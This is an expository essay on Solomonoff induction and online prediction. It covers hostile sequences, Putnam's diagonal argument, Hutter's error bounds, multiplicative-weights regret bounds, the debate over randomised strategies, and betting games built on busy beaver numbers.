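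An upper limit on stakes also affects which sequences a gambler can beat. *Integer Valued Betting strategies and Turing Degrees* (2015) describes the old French strategy of doubling the stake with each bet. Suppose a sequence consists of blocks, each containing at least one 1. A gambler can bet $1 that the next bit is 1, then $2, then $4, until a 1 appears, and then sit out the rest of the block. This earns her exactly $1 per block. Bienvenu and colleagues let the blocks get longer slowly enough for her winnings to cover the larger stakes she may need. They construct such a sequence on which no gambler with a maximum bet wins without limit.

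If a gambler can bet fractions of a dollar, her strategy can be split into two, one that copies only her bets on 0 and another that copies only her bets on 1, each staking the same proportion of its own money as she does. The growth of her fortune is the product of the growth of the other two, so if she wins without limit, at least one of them does too. *Aspects of Muchnik's paradox in restricted betting* (2022) shows that with whole-dollar stakes, some successful strategies cannot be replaced by a successful strategy that bets only on 0 or only on 1.

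These results concern the most that betting strategies can achieve when no player can lose more than they started with. The third game also removes that protection, so a player who no longer has an edge must keep betting a dollar and can lose without limit.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hostile sequences go back at least to 1963, when the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used one against Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had tried to develop an inductive logic to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam took Carnap's goal to be a universal learning machine and offered a proof that no such machine could exist.

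The proof uses two requirements. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the machine's probability that the pattern will continue must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the machine must be computable. If a machine is computable, another program can print, at every step, a bit to which the machine gives a probability of at most 1/2, as in the earlier proof that no program can compute M's forecasts. The resulting sequence follows a computable pattern, so the machine fails the first requirement.

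Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's own version of the second requirement was weaker, since one only had to be able to compute how many more confirming observations would push the probability above 1/2. This is still enough to construct a hostile sequence, though the machine mispredicts it only occasionally. A program can write 1s until the machine gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and start again.

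Sterkenburg uses the same idea to prove that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. If one could, another program could write 1s until the approximated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because M's probability for another 1 converges to 1 on any sequence that ends in unbroken 1s. The program would therefore produce a computable sequence in which M infinitely often gave the actual next bit a probability below 1/2, which is impossible.

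In the fixed-stake game, a computable rival can gain more on a computable player than on the Solomonoff player. On the sequence hostile to a computable player F, a program can run F and call the opposite, winning every round and gaining two dollars per round on F. No program can do this to the Solomonoff player, because its hostile sequence is not computable. By the betting argument above, every computable rule is right about half the time on that sequence over a long game. Any program, whether a sophisticated one or "always 0", therefore gains about a dollar per round on the Solomonoff player.

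Putnam thought that scientists could avoid this problem by keeping a list of the hypotheses proposed so far and predicting with the first one that fitted all the data. This method finds the true pattern if it is computable and someone eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that its success depends on where the proposals come from. If a program generates them, the whole method is computable and therefore has a computable hostile sequence. No program can generate a list of every computable pattern. A Bayesian who could add hypotheses from outside would have the same advantage, so the argument doesn't favour Putnam's method over Carnap's.

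More computing power doesn't help either. If the players can look up which programs halt, a hostile sequence can be computed using the same information, and Sterkenburg points out that the argument then repeats at every higher level.

### Few mistakes when the source is computable

When Yudkowsky objected to scoring the game by right and wrong calls, Dai replied that some proofs about Solomonoff prediction do count errors, and quoted Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2000). Solomonoff had proved that M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities when a computable process generates the data. Hutter points out that this result alone didn't rule out a player using M making infinitely many mistakes where a player who knew the process would make only finitely many.

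Hutter compares the Solomonoff player with an informed player, who knows the true probabilities and always calls the likelier bit. Let E be the number of mistakes the informed player expects to make in n rounds. Then the Solomonoff player's expected number of extra mistakes is less than

H + √(4EH + H²)

Here H is the expected extra loss, measured in natural logarithms, from forecasting with M instead of the true probabilities. By the bound from the first game, H is at most about K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source.

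If the source is a program that prints one definite sequence, the informed player makes no mistakes, and the bound becomes 2H. For a 100-bit program, that means at most about 139 mistakes in an infinite game, apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine. If the source is noisy and the informed player is wrong 30% of the time, the bound for the same K is about 980 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and about 9,200 in a million. The bound on extra mistakes falls from about 10% of rounds to under 1%, so the player meets the weakest of the three standards, which requires regret per round to shrink toward zero.

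The bound holds because the Solomonoff player guesses differently from the informed player only when M's forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of 1/2. If the true probability is far from 1/2, M must be badly wrong, and the limit on H means this can't happen often. If the true probability is close to 1/2, either guess is almost as good as the other. Hutter shows that in each round the Solomonoff player's chance of a mistake is below (1 + A)e + (1 + A/4 + 1/A)h, where e is the informed player's chance of a mistake, h is that round's contribution to H, and A is any positive number. Adding up the rounds and choosing the best A gives the square root in the bound.

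Hutter also works through a game with fixed stakes. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, and the other with two black and four white. He chooses between them by a computable rule. A player pays $3 per round to guess the colour and gets $5 back if she is right. If she knows the rule, she is right two-thirds of the time and makes about 33 cents per round. The bound guarantees the Solomonoff player an expected profit after about 229 rounds per bit of the rule's shortest program, again apart from a constant. For a 20-bit program, that is about 4,600 rounds.

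These guarantees don't cover the hostile sequence, on which the Solomonoff player is always wrong. The player makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence, so the hostile sequence can't be computable. It therefore has no finite K, and the bound doesn't apply.

### Is the game unfair?

In the discussion of cousin_it's three games, one commenter called the third unfair. Against hostile input, the Solomonoff player correctly learns to give each bit a probability near 1/2, meaning that it doesn't know what comes next. The game still forces it to guess, and the next bit is always the one it considers slightly less likely. The commenter argued that the problem would disappear if the player could decline to guess.

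Whether it does depends on the payoffs. If passing pays nothing, the Solomonoff player still calls whenever M's forecast differs from 1/2, because it expects a small profit. If each call also costs two cents, the player calls only when M gives one bit a probability above 51%. Suppose the fair coin has a weight of 2^−10 and the environment always outputs the less likely bit under M, even when the player passes. Then the player calls in at most 343 rounds and loses less than $350 in total, however long the game lasts. "Always 0" pays the fee every round and is right about half the time, so it eventually falls further and further behind the Solomonoff player.

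The reply to the commenter was that in real life one sometimes can't say "I don't know" and has to choose an action. This seems right, since a doctor may have to either give a drug or withhold it, and waiting also has consequences. The commenter identified what makes the losses in this game so large, but didn't show that such situations never occur in the real world.

Another commenter complained that the same trick works against every method of reasoning. The reply was that the trick is a fair argument against any method said to win every game. cousin_it then asked why the first game should count in favour of Solomonoff induction if the third couldn't count against it. One reply was that the third game is just as bad for every competing method, while the first favours only Solomonoff induction.

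That reply works as a defence of M against other deterministic methods, since each of them also does badly on some sequence. But the stronger claim, that no computable rival can outdo the Solomonoff player by more than a fixed amount, is still false, because "always 0" is computable and its lead grows without limit.

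## Guessing at random: what a randomising player can guarantee

A commenter on *does solomonoff always win*, cousin_it's comparison of the three games, asked why the player couldn't use a source of pure randomness to guess. cousin_it answered that the Solomonoff player's beliefs depend only on the previous bits. But another player could hold the same prior and also flip coins.

A player who flips a fair coin in every round expects to break even on the hostile sequence, but also on 000…, where "always 0" wins every time. The computer scientist Paul Christiano replied to cousin_it with a method that does well on both. The player keeps a weight on every computable strategy, cuts the weights of those that do badly, and picks a strategy at random with probability proportional to its weight. The method works, but its regret, meaning its expected shortfall against the best computable strategy, is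 not a constant. Christiano had written that in expectation the method does as well as that strategy "to within a constant".

### The algorithm

Christiano's method is an old one in the theory of online learning, where the strategies go by the name of "experts". It has several names, including multiplicative weights and Hedge. In the fixed-stake game it works as follows:

1. Before the game, give each strategy i a starting weight w_i, so that the weights add up to one. A strategy with a short program gets more weight, as in M.
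2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and make the call it recommends.
3. When the bit arrives, multiply the weight of every strategy that was wrong by e^−η, and leave the others alone. The positive number η, the learning rate, sets how harsh the penalty is.
4. Make a fresh random draw in the next round.

Suppose there are only three strategies: "always 0", "always 1" and "alternate", which calls 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If each mistake halves a strategy's weight and the bits are 1010, the game goes like this:

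| Round | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "alternate" | Chance that the player calls 1 | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

A Bayesian who thought that each strategy had the same fixed chance of being right in every round would change the weights in the same way. But in round 4, the Bayesian would definitely call 0, while this player calls 0 with probability 3/4.

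### The bound

The proof follows the total weight W of all the strategies, as does the one in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Let q be the player's chance of a wrong call in some round. Strategies with a share q of the total weight are about to be wrong, so the round multiplies W by 1 − q + q e^−η. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this factor:

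1 − q + q e^−η ≤ e^(−ηq + η²/8)

W starts at 1. Adding up q over T rounds gives the player's expected number of mistakes, L, so at the end

W ≤ e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

On the other hand, W includes the weight of strategy i. If that strategy made L_i mistakes, its weight is now w_i e^(−ηL_i), and W can't be smaller than that. The proof of dominance uses the same step. Putting the two inequalities together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

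L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8

The bound holds for every strategy i and every sequence, computable or not. A harsher penalty shrinks the second term, which comes from having to find strategy i among the others, but increases the third, which comes from overreacting to luck. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln(1/w_i)/T), which makes the two terms equal and their sum √(T ln(1/w_i)/2). When K strategies start with equal weights, this is the bound √((T/2) ln K), which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

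For a game of 10,000 rounds and a rival with weight 2^−20, ln(1/w_i) is about 13.9 and the best η is about 0.105, so each mistake cuts a strategy's weight by 10%. The two terms are about 132 each, so the player expects to make at most 263 more mistakes than the rival. Each mistake costs $2 compared with a correct call, so she expects to be at most $527 behind. In a million rounds, with η adjusted, the limit is about 2,630 extra mistakes. That is ten times as many, but the regret per round falls from 2.6% to 0.26%.

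The Solomonoff player loses $10,000 in 10,000 rounds on the sequence hostile to it. On the same sequence, at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" finishes at zero or above, so if both have a weight of 2^−10, a randomising player with a suitable η expects to lose at most $372.

The bound in the first game had no term that grew with T. Players in that game announce forecasts, so the player can announce the weighted average of all the strategies' forecasts and needs no random draw. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, multiplying by e^(−η × loss) is the same as Bayesian updating. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the bound for this kind of averaging as ln(1/w_i)/η, which is the constant from the first game in natural logarithms. In the fixed-stake game, the bound has a third term because the player must call either 0 or 1 and cannot announce a value in between.

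### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The best η depends on T, which the player may not know. One remedy is to guess T and restart with a smaller η whenever the game outlasts the guess. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, analysed a smoother method. Their analysis allows an infinite list of strategies with unequal weights, such as the class of all computable predictors. cousin_it thought Christiano's claim, if true, would be "a new and important result", but a version with the correct growth rate had appeared six years earlier.

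They start with a player who follows whichever strategy has lost the least so far. This can fail badly. Suppose the first strategy's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the second's are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, …. The player then loses every round after the first, even though each strategy loses only about half the time.

To avoid this, Hutter and Poland's player adds noise to the scores. Strategy i starts with a handicap of k_i = ln(1/w_i), and the player draws a random number q_i for it from an exponential distribution. In round t she follows the strategy with the lowest value of

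past losses + (k_i − q_i)/η_t

With η_t = 1/√t, her expected regret after T rounds is at most (k_i + 2)√T, whatever T turns out to be. For the 20-bit rival and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,590 mistakes, six times the earlier figure.

The bound gets worse quickly as rivals get more complicated, because k_i is outside the square root. Hutter and Poland fixed this by running one copy of the method for each level of complexity and another copy to choose among them. For a 100-bit rival and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from about 7,130 extra mistakes to about 3,470.

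### Why no player can stay within a constant

If the bits come from fair coin flips, every player's expected winnings are zero. But the better of "always 0" and "always 1" usually ends up ahead, because the flips rarely come out exactly even. After two rounds, the better of these two players has won $2 if the sequence is 00 or 11 and $0 if it is 01 or 10, an average of $1.

After n rounds, the better constant player's total, averaged over all sequences, is about √(2n/π) dollars, or roughly 0.8√n. That is $80 after 10,000 rounds and about $800 after a million. If a randomising player's expected total were at most c below the better constant player's on every sequence, her average over all sequences would be at least about 0.8√n − c. Her average is zero, so no constant c works for every n. A guarantee with c = $1,000, for example, is impossible after about 1.6 million rounds.

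The argument holds however much computing power the player has and however it uses randomness, and it needs only two very simple rivals. So no player can meet the additive standard in the third game. The randomising player meets only the weakest of the three standards, which is that regret per round shrinks toward zero.

There is a reading of Christiano's phrase on which it is nearly right. The inequality −ln(1 − u) ≥ u gives a second bound from the same proof:

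L ≤ (η L_i + ln(1/w_i))/(1 − e^−η)

With η = 0.1, the player expects at most 5% more mistakes than the rival, plus about 146 for a 20-bit rival. If the rival makes only finitely many mistakes, her expected number of mistakes is also finite. But if the rival is wrong half the time, the extra 5% grows in proportion to the length of the game.

For two strategies, the coin-flip figure is also essentially the best a player can achieve. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) describes the method that Thomas Cover found in 1967. It limits the expected regret to √(T/2π) + 1/2 mistakes, which is 40 mistakes, or about $80, in 10,000 rounds. Hedge with equal weights guarantees only a limit of 59 mistakes.

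Cover's player calculates the chance that the strategy that is behind would overtake the other if coin flips decided the remaining rounds, counting a tie as half. She then follows that strategy with that probability. If it is 20 mistakes behind, the probability is about 26% with 1,000 rounds left and about 2% with 100 rounds left. Greenstreet and colleagues found a faster version that also handles losses between 0 and 1.

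These methods require the player to know the length of the game. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues proved in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) that a player who doesn't know the length can keep her regret to about 0.65√t mistakes at every time t, and that this is the best possible guarantee. After 10,000 rounds, that is about 65 mistakes.

Exact answers get harder to find as the number of strategies grows. One proposed worst case ranks the strategies by score and in each round lets either the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones gain, with equal probability. Calder and Drenska (2026) report in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that this is the worst case for up to four strategies, and that a different fixed pattern is worst for five. They proved that for six or more, no fixed pattern based on rank is always the worst. The worst case must then also depend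 on how far apart the scores are, and nobody has described it exactly. A mixture over all programs contains infinitely many strategies, so an exact solution for it seems far off, though the growth rate is clear.

### Supermartingales with bounded increments

cousin_it wanted something stronger than Christiano's bound. The money game has a maximal supermartingale, as Muchnik states, so perhaps the fixed-stake game has one too. In *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, cousin_it defined a "supermartingale with bounded increments" as a function X on bit strings that satisfies three conditions:

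- X is 0 before the first bit.
- The average of X(x0) and X(x1) is at most X(x).
- Neither X(x0) nor X(x1) exceeds X(x) by more than 1.

X is the running total of a player who can win at most a dollar per round, has no advantage over a fair coin, and may go into debt. cousin_it asked whether, among such functions that a program can approximate from below, one beats every other up to an additive constant that doesn't depend on the string.

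The answer is no, by the coin-flip argument. Let F(x) be the number of 0s in x minus the number of 1s, which is the total of "always 0". Both F and −F satisfy the conditions. If X stayed within a constant c of both, X(x) would be at least |F(x)| − c for every string. The average of |F| over all strings of length n is about 0.8√n, and the second condition keeps the average of X at or below 0. So c would have to be at least about 0.8√n for every n, which is impossible for a constant.

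A commenter had already suggested F and −F as the counterexample, with a different argument. On a random sequence, F wanders away from zero and back. To keep up with both functions, X would have to gain a dollar for each step away from zero, but it couldn't predict when F would turn back, so it would lose about a dollar on each return, infinitely often. The commenter then doubted this argument because random walks take so long to return. Averaging over all strings avoids the problem. cousin_it also asked on MathOverflow, a question site for mathematicians, and was delighted with the result, but his comment doesn't give the answer.

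The same commenter asked about a weaker goal, losing less than any given amount ε per round. cousin_it pointed out that multiplicative weights over F and −F achieves this, with an additive constant that grows as ε shrinks. If each starts with weight 1/2, the bound in dollars is 2 ln 2/η + ηT/4. A limit of one cent per round requires η = 0.04, which makes the constant about $35. A limit of a tenth of a cent requires η = 0.004, which makes it about $347.

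### A mixture outside its own class

M belongs to the class of predictors that it beats. cousin_it found that multiplicative weights over lower semicomputable strategies doesn't seem to have this property. He said a program can approximate the mixture, but not from below. He also said he had left out several pages of algebra and might simply have failed to find a proof.

This is plausible. M(x) is a sum with fixed weights, so raising the estimate of any term raises the estimate of the sum. In multiplicative weights, the player's chance of calling 1 is a share of the total weight. A better estimate of one strategy's record can raise that strategy's share and lower the others', so the estimate of the player's chance can move in either direction. M's next-bit forecasts have the same defect, because they are also ratios.

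By Putnam's argument, no computable player can keep her regret per round near zero against all computable strategies. If a program could calculate the randomising player's probabilities, another program could print a sequence on which she would expect to win almost nothing, while a computable rival who knew the sequence would win a dollar in every round. Christiano's player, like the Solomonoff player, is therefore uncomputable.

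But a real program can run the method on a finite list of strategies. With 1,000 strategies and equal weights, its expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is at most 186 more than the best strategy's. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses a version in which some strategies make no prediction in some rounds, and proves its bound with the same lemma.

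### Choosing one strategy and keeping it

After what he called five minutes' thought, cousin_it found a much simpler method for games in which a player's total never goes below zero. The player picks one strategy at the start, with probability w_i for strategy i, and follows it for the rest of the game. Her expected total is then

Σ w_j × (total of strategy j) ≥ w_i × (total of strategy i)

No total is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. The player therefore meets the multiplicative standard in expectation. The argument also holds when earlier moves affect later payoffs, because the player makes the same moves as the strategy she follows.

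cousin_it thought the method looked "kinda stupid", and the money game shows why. Suppose a rival with weight 2^−20 turns $1 into $1 billion, and every other strategy goes broke. The player's expected total is $954, but she has about one chance in a million of holding the billion and otherwise has nothing. A player who divides her dollar among the strategies at the start has $954 for certain.

The theorem fails in the third game because totals can be negative. If the rival with weight 2^−20 is always right and all the others are always wrong, a player who picks one strategy expects to lose almost $1,000 in 1,000 rounds. To do well there, she needs to move away from losing strategies, as multiplicative weights does.

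### What the method requires

Christiano stated that, for multiplicative weights, the payoff in each round must be bounded and must depend only on the move in that round.

Without a limit on payoffs, one bad round can outweigh everything learned before it. For a finite list of strategies, *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a regret bound that adapts to losses of any size. The regret is at most (√5/2)(1 + ln(1/w_i)) times the square root of Σ r_t², where r_t is the gap between the best and worst losses in round t. If the stakes are constant, the bound after T rounds grows like √T. If the stakes double every round, the square root alone exceeds the final stake, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

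The second condition matters because the player keeps switching between strategies. After each round, she updates their weights using what each strategy would have earned in that round. If earlier moves change what is available later, following a strategy's advice now may not earn her what she would have earned by following it from the start.

The guarantee also requires the environment to choose the bit without knowing the player's random draw. Otherwise it can make her wrong every time, as it can with a deterministic player. It may know the algorithm, all the weights and all her past calls. Hutter and Poland proved that the bounds for their method hold even when the environment reacts to past calls, provided that the player draws new random numbers in each round. If she used one draw for the whole game, the environment could eventually work it out and exploit it. Their proof also assumes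 that she sees how every strategy did in each round, as she does here once the bit arrives.

Fresh draws also make the player's results more reliable. If she expects 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, then by Hutter and Poland's inequality the chance that the actual number differs from this by 274 or more is at most 1.4%. For a player who draws only once, at the start, they could guarantee only that the chance of making at least c times the expected number of mistakes is at most 1/c.

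### Does randomising concede that there is an adversary?

In the 2009 exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky asked whether Dai was assuming an adversary smarter than the player. He called that assumption "the sort of reasoning that leads people to adopt randomized algorithms". He set out the objection at length in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, which compares a deterministic and a randomised version of the method. Both halve a strategy's weight after each mistake. The deterministic version makes whichever call has more weight. If the best of n strategies makes m mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes, and the randomised version makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n on average. With 1,024 strategies, the best of which makes 4,000 mistakes, these limits are about 9,660 and 5,570.

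Yudkowsky accepted both proofs but denied that randomising makes the player any smarter. He argued that the better bound would no longer hold if an adversary had a copy of her random bits, even though her calls would be exactly the same. The improvement therefore depends on assuming that the adversary can predict deterministic calls but not random ones. He also noted that a smaller upper bound on mistakes doesn't mean fewer mistakes in practice. He predicted that on real problems, where the environment usually can't predict the player's calls, the deterministic version should do better, provided that some strategies beat chance.

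He also compared the randomised version to a familiar error, but the comparison is misleading for a long game. If 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue, a player who guesses blue 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time and would do better to guess blue every time. The randomised player's weights depend on total mistakes, so they don't settle at 70:30. After 100 cards, "always blue" has typically made 40 fewer mistakes than "always red". With equal starting weights and even the mild penalty of η = 0.105, the player then guesses red only about 1.5% of the time.

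Yudkowsky's more general argument is hard to dispute. A random strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the probabilities over environments are fixed and the environments don't react to how the player chooses, at least one of those deterministic strategies does as well on average as the mixture. A player who fully trusts her prior therefore has no reason to randomise. *The Power of Noise* nevertheless sides with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued against Yudkowsky that randomness can help, and denies that the two men disagreed only about words.

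The two sides seem to want different things. Yudkowsky wants the best average result under a prior, while regret bounds give a guarantee on every sequence. A player can want such a guarantee without believing that an adversary exists, much as someone can insure a house without expecting a fire. The environment doesn't need a mind to produce the worst case, either. Greenstreet and colleagues note that sequences fixed in advance are enough to find the worst case for a randomising player. The hostile sequence for a deterministic player is also fixed in advance. A commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* gave the example of estimating an integral by sampling a function on a regular grid. If the function has a repeating pattern that matches the grid, every sample may land on a peak. Random sampling makes that unlikely.

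Randomising gives a weaker guarantee when the sequence is computable. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence. The earlier bound limits the Solomonoff player to about 139 mistakes in an infinite game, apart from a constant. With η = 0.105, the bound for the randomising player is about 693. Whether randomising is worth the weaker bound depends on how likely the environment is to happen to oppose the Solomonoff player's predictions. cousin_it objected that Yudkowsky could justify calling such environments rare only with a prior over all of mathematics, including uncomputable universes, and cousin_it knew of no such prior.

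## Bets on an uncomputable sequence with no opponent

Yudkowsky suspected that only an adversary could make the Solomonoff player lose without limit. On 11 June 2009 he asked in Dai's thread whether there was "some more natural case". Dai replied the next day with a betting game on a fixed sequence that no program can print. The sequence's definition uses the busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any function a program can compute, and doesn't mention M or any player's guesses.

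### Busy beaver numbers

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step it reads one square, and a rule for its current internal state determines either what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, or that it halts. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, the more rules a machine has, the harder it can be to tell whether it will halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó made this into a game where the goal is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before halting.

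The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take on a tape of 0s and still halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the fifth is 47,176,870, based on a list of 181,385,789 machines and whether each one halts. The sixth is far too large to write out. Aaronson reports in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that Pavel Kropitz showed in 2022 that it exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on).

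Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* gives a short proof that no program computes BB(n). If a program could compute BB(n), or even some number at least as large, one could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

Aaronson shows that mathematical proof is also limited, because any sound set of axioms can determine only finitely many values of BB(n). There is a machine that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms determined BB(n) for machines of that size, they would also prove that this machine never halts, and therefore that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency.

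### The game

The sequence in Dai's game is BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. It starts 101111110, followed by 107 more 1s and a 0 in round 117. The next run of 1s has length BB(8).

In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays one unit if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^−100 units whatever the bit is. If the unit is a dollar, that is less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent.

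| Run of 1s | Rounds, including the final 0 | "Always 0" earns | "Always 1" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB(1) = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^−30 |
| BB(2) = 6 | 7 | 1 | 5.5 × 10^−30 |
| BB(4) = 107 | 108 | 1 | 8.5 × 10^−29 |
| BB(8) | BB(8) + 1 | 1 | more than BB(8)/2^100 |

Someone who knows the rule can bet on 0 in rounds 2, 9 and 117, because she knows the first few busy beaver numbers. After that she should bet on 1 every time. She can't calculate when the next 0 will come, but she can prove that by then the tiny payoffs will have added up to vastly more than one unit.

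A cleverer strategy might bet on 1 most of the time and save its bets on 0 for promising rounds. Dai stated, without giving a proof, that "always bet on 1" is better than any other computable strategy. This is true apart from a finite amount, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a computable strategy catches a 0 with its mth bet on 0 since the previous one. It gains one unit and gives up m payments of 2^−100, so it comes out ahead only if m is below 2^100.
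2. In that case, the strategy's program and the number m are enough to calculate BB(2^(n+1)) from BB(2^n). One runs the strategy on the known part of the sequence, feeds it 1s, and stops at its mth bet on 0.
3. For large n, no program of fixed length can do this. If one could, a machine with fewer than 2^(n+1) states could calculate BB(2^(n+1)) and then run for longer than that, contradicting the definition.

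So any computable strategy gets ahead of "always bet on 1" in only finitely many gaps between 0s. The doubling provides the margin that the third step uses. Aaronson listed as an open problem how much extra information one needs to compute BB(n + 1) from BB(n).

### Where the Solomonoff player bets on 0

Dai noted that M makes two kinds of error on this sequence. It gives the next 0 too little probability late in a gap, and it gives another 0 too much probability for quite a while after a 0. An example he posted in 2008 relied on the first error, and this game relies on the second.

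The Solomonoff player bets on 0 whenever M gives a 0 a probability above 2^−100. Dai argued that this happens in every round whose number has a description shorter than 100 bits, given the runs so far. After a run of length BB(2^n), such rounds include 2 × BB(2^n), 2 × BB(2^n) + 1 and 3 × BB(2^n)² + 4. If one of these rounds takes 30 bits to specify, M gives a 0 there a probability of roughly 2^−30, so the bet looks about 2^70 times as good as the certain payment. For large n, however, the round of the next 0 has no description that short, so the player bets on 1 when the 0 comes and gets nothing for its bets on 0.

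Dai concluded that the Solomonoff player does "infinitely worse" than the human. The thread doesn't give the loss per gap, but his criterion limits it. There are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the player makes fewer than 2^100 of these bets in each gap. It loses 2^−100 on each, or less than one unit in total. Over the same gap, "always bet on 1" earns an astronomical sum, and the Solomonoff player earns nearly all of it. The game is therefore a problem only for the additive standard, which requires that the player never fall more than a fixed amount behind. If the player kept losing even 2^−100 in every gap, its total loss would eventually exceed any fixed amount.

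Dai's argument doesn't prove that this happens. He disregarded the length of the description of the earlier runs, as if the player began each gap equally ready to expect a 0 in a simple round. But M can learn from the earlier gaps. For example, a program can recognise the round in each gap where a 0 would make the run exactly twice as long as the previous one. The bit in that round is always 1, so M's probability for a 0 there tends to zero, and the player eventually stops betting on it.

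The proof uses M before normalisation. Let x be the sequence up to such a round.

- A program can recognise the strings x0 that contain a 0 of this kind for the first time. None of them is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most one. By a standard theorem, M(x0) is then at most a constant times 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts.
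- Suppose 2^−K(x) stayed above a fixed fraction of M(x1) in infinitely many gaps. Then the length of the shortest program for x would reveal M(x1) to within a constant factor. With that information, one can build a predictor in the mixture that adds a fixed fraction of M's own probability each time such a round goes by. Its probability would eventually exceed any multiple of M's, which contradicts dominance.

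M(x0) therefore becomes negligible compared with M(x1). The same proof works for any rule that lets a program use the earlier bits to pick out rounds, as long as the bit in those rounds is always 1 from some gap on. All of Dai's examples follow such rules, so the player loses only a finite amount on each, although the player may go through an enormous number of gaps before the losses stop. Other rounds have short descriptions that take too long to work out before the round arrives. Dai's argument doesn't settle how M behaves in those rounds, so it leaves open whether the total loss is infinite.

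### A slower sequence

Dai expected the objection that the player loses too rarely in this game. He suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a sequence S(n), in which each term is the smallest integer that cannot be described in 100 bits or fewer, given the earlier terms. There are fewer than 2^101 such descriptions, so no run is longer than about 2^101 rounds. A run of that length would still take about 80 trillion years at a billion rounds per second.

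With the original payoffs, this version doesn't clearly favour the human. "Always bet on 1" earns at most about two units per gap and may earn less than one, while "always bet on 0" earns exactly one. Raising the threshold from 100 bits to 200 would fix this. Any number below about 2^180 can be written out in fewer than 200 bits, so every run would have a length of at least about 2^180, and "always bet on 1" would earn at least about 2^80 units per gap.

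Neither sequence needs an opponent, but each must come from a source that does something no program can do. Ruling out such sources would mean assuming that nature produces only computable patterns, a stance Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. Evidence of such a source would also be hard to find. In the busy beaver game, a short program that prints the first 117 bits and then 1s forever correctly predicts the next BB(8) rounds, far more than anyone could watch.

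### Comparing bets without computing them

The game was one example of a more general idea. A day earlier, Dai had described a person who believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and who receives BB(101) if she correctly bets on 0. She can't compute either number, but BB(101) is larger than BB(100) because adding a state to the record-holding machine can make it run one step longer. Her expected payoff from the bet is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1. If the alternative is a certain payoff of 1, she can prove that she should bet on 0.

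So a person whose reasoning is computable can use probabilities that she can't compute. The guarantee in the first game covers rivals whose forecasts a program can calculate. But Dai argued that if she may write her forecasts in mathematical notation instead of decimals, Solomonoff's distribution is no longer guaranteed to be best even at forecasting.

The single number 1/BB(100) isn't enough to put her outside the mixture. About 1,730 bits are enough to identify the record holder among the 401^200 machines with 100 states, and a program containing those bits can compute BB(100). M may do worse than her for a while, but its extra total loss is bounded by a constant. To escape the mixture, she needs a rule that refers to infinitely many uncomputable values. Dai's rule for the busy beaver game does this by setting the probability of a 1 in round i equal to the ith bit of the sequence. Under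 logarithmic scoring, a player who could submit that rule as her forecast would have no loss, while M's total loss would grow without limit.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure what Dai meant. The mixture already contains every computable and consistent probability distribution, so he asked whether Dai wanted to add inconsistent ones, which he thought would need a much clearer justification. Demski suggested "incompletely specified" as a better description than "inconsistent". If a distribution refers to busy beaver numbers, the reasoner's logic can prove some facts about it but not others. He also had trouble seeing how a reasoner could act on such a distribution without knowing the actual utilities.

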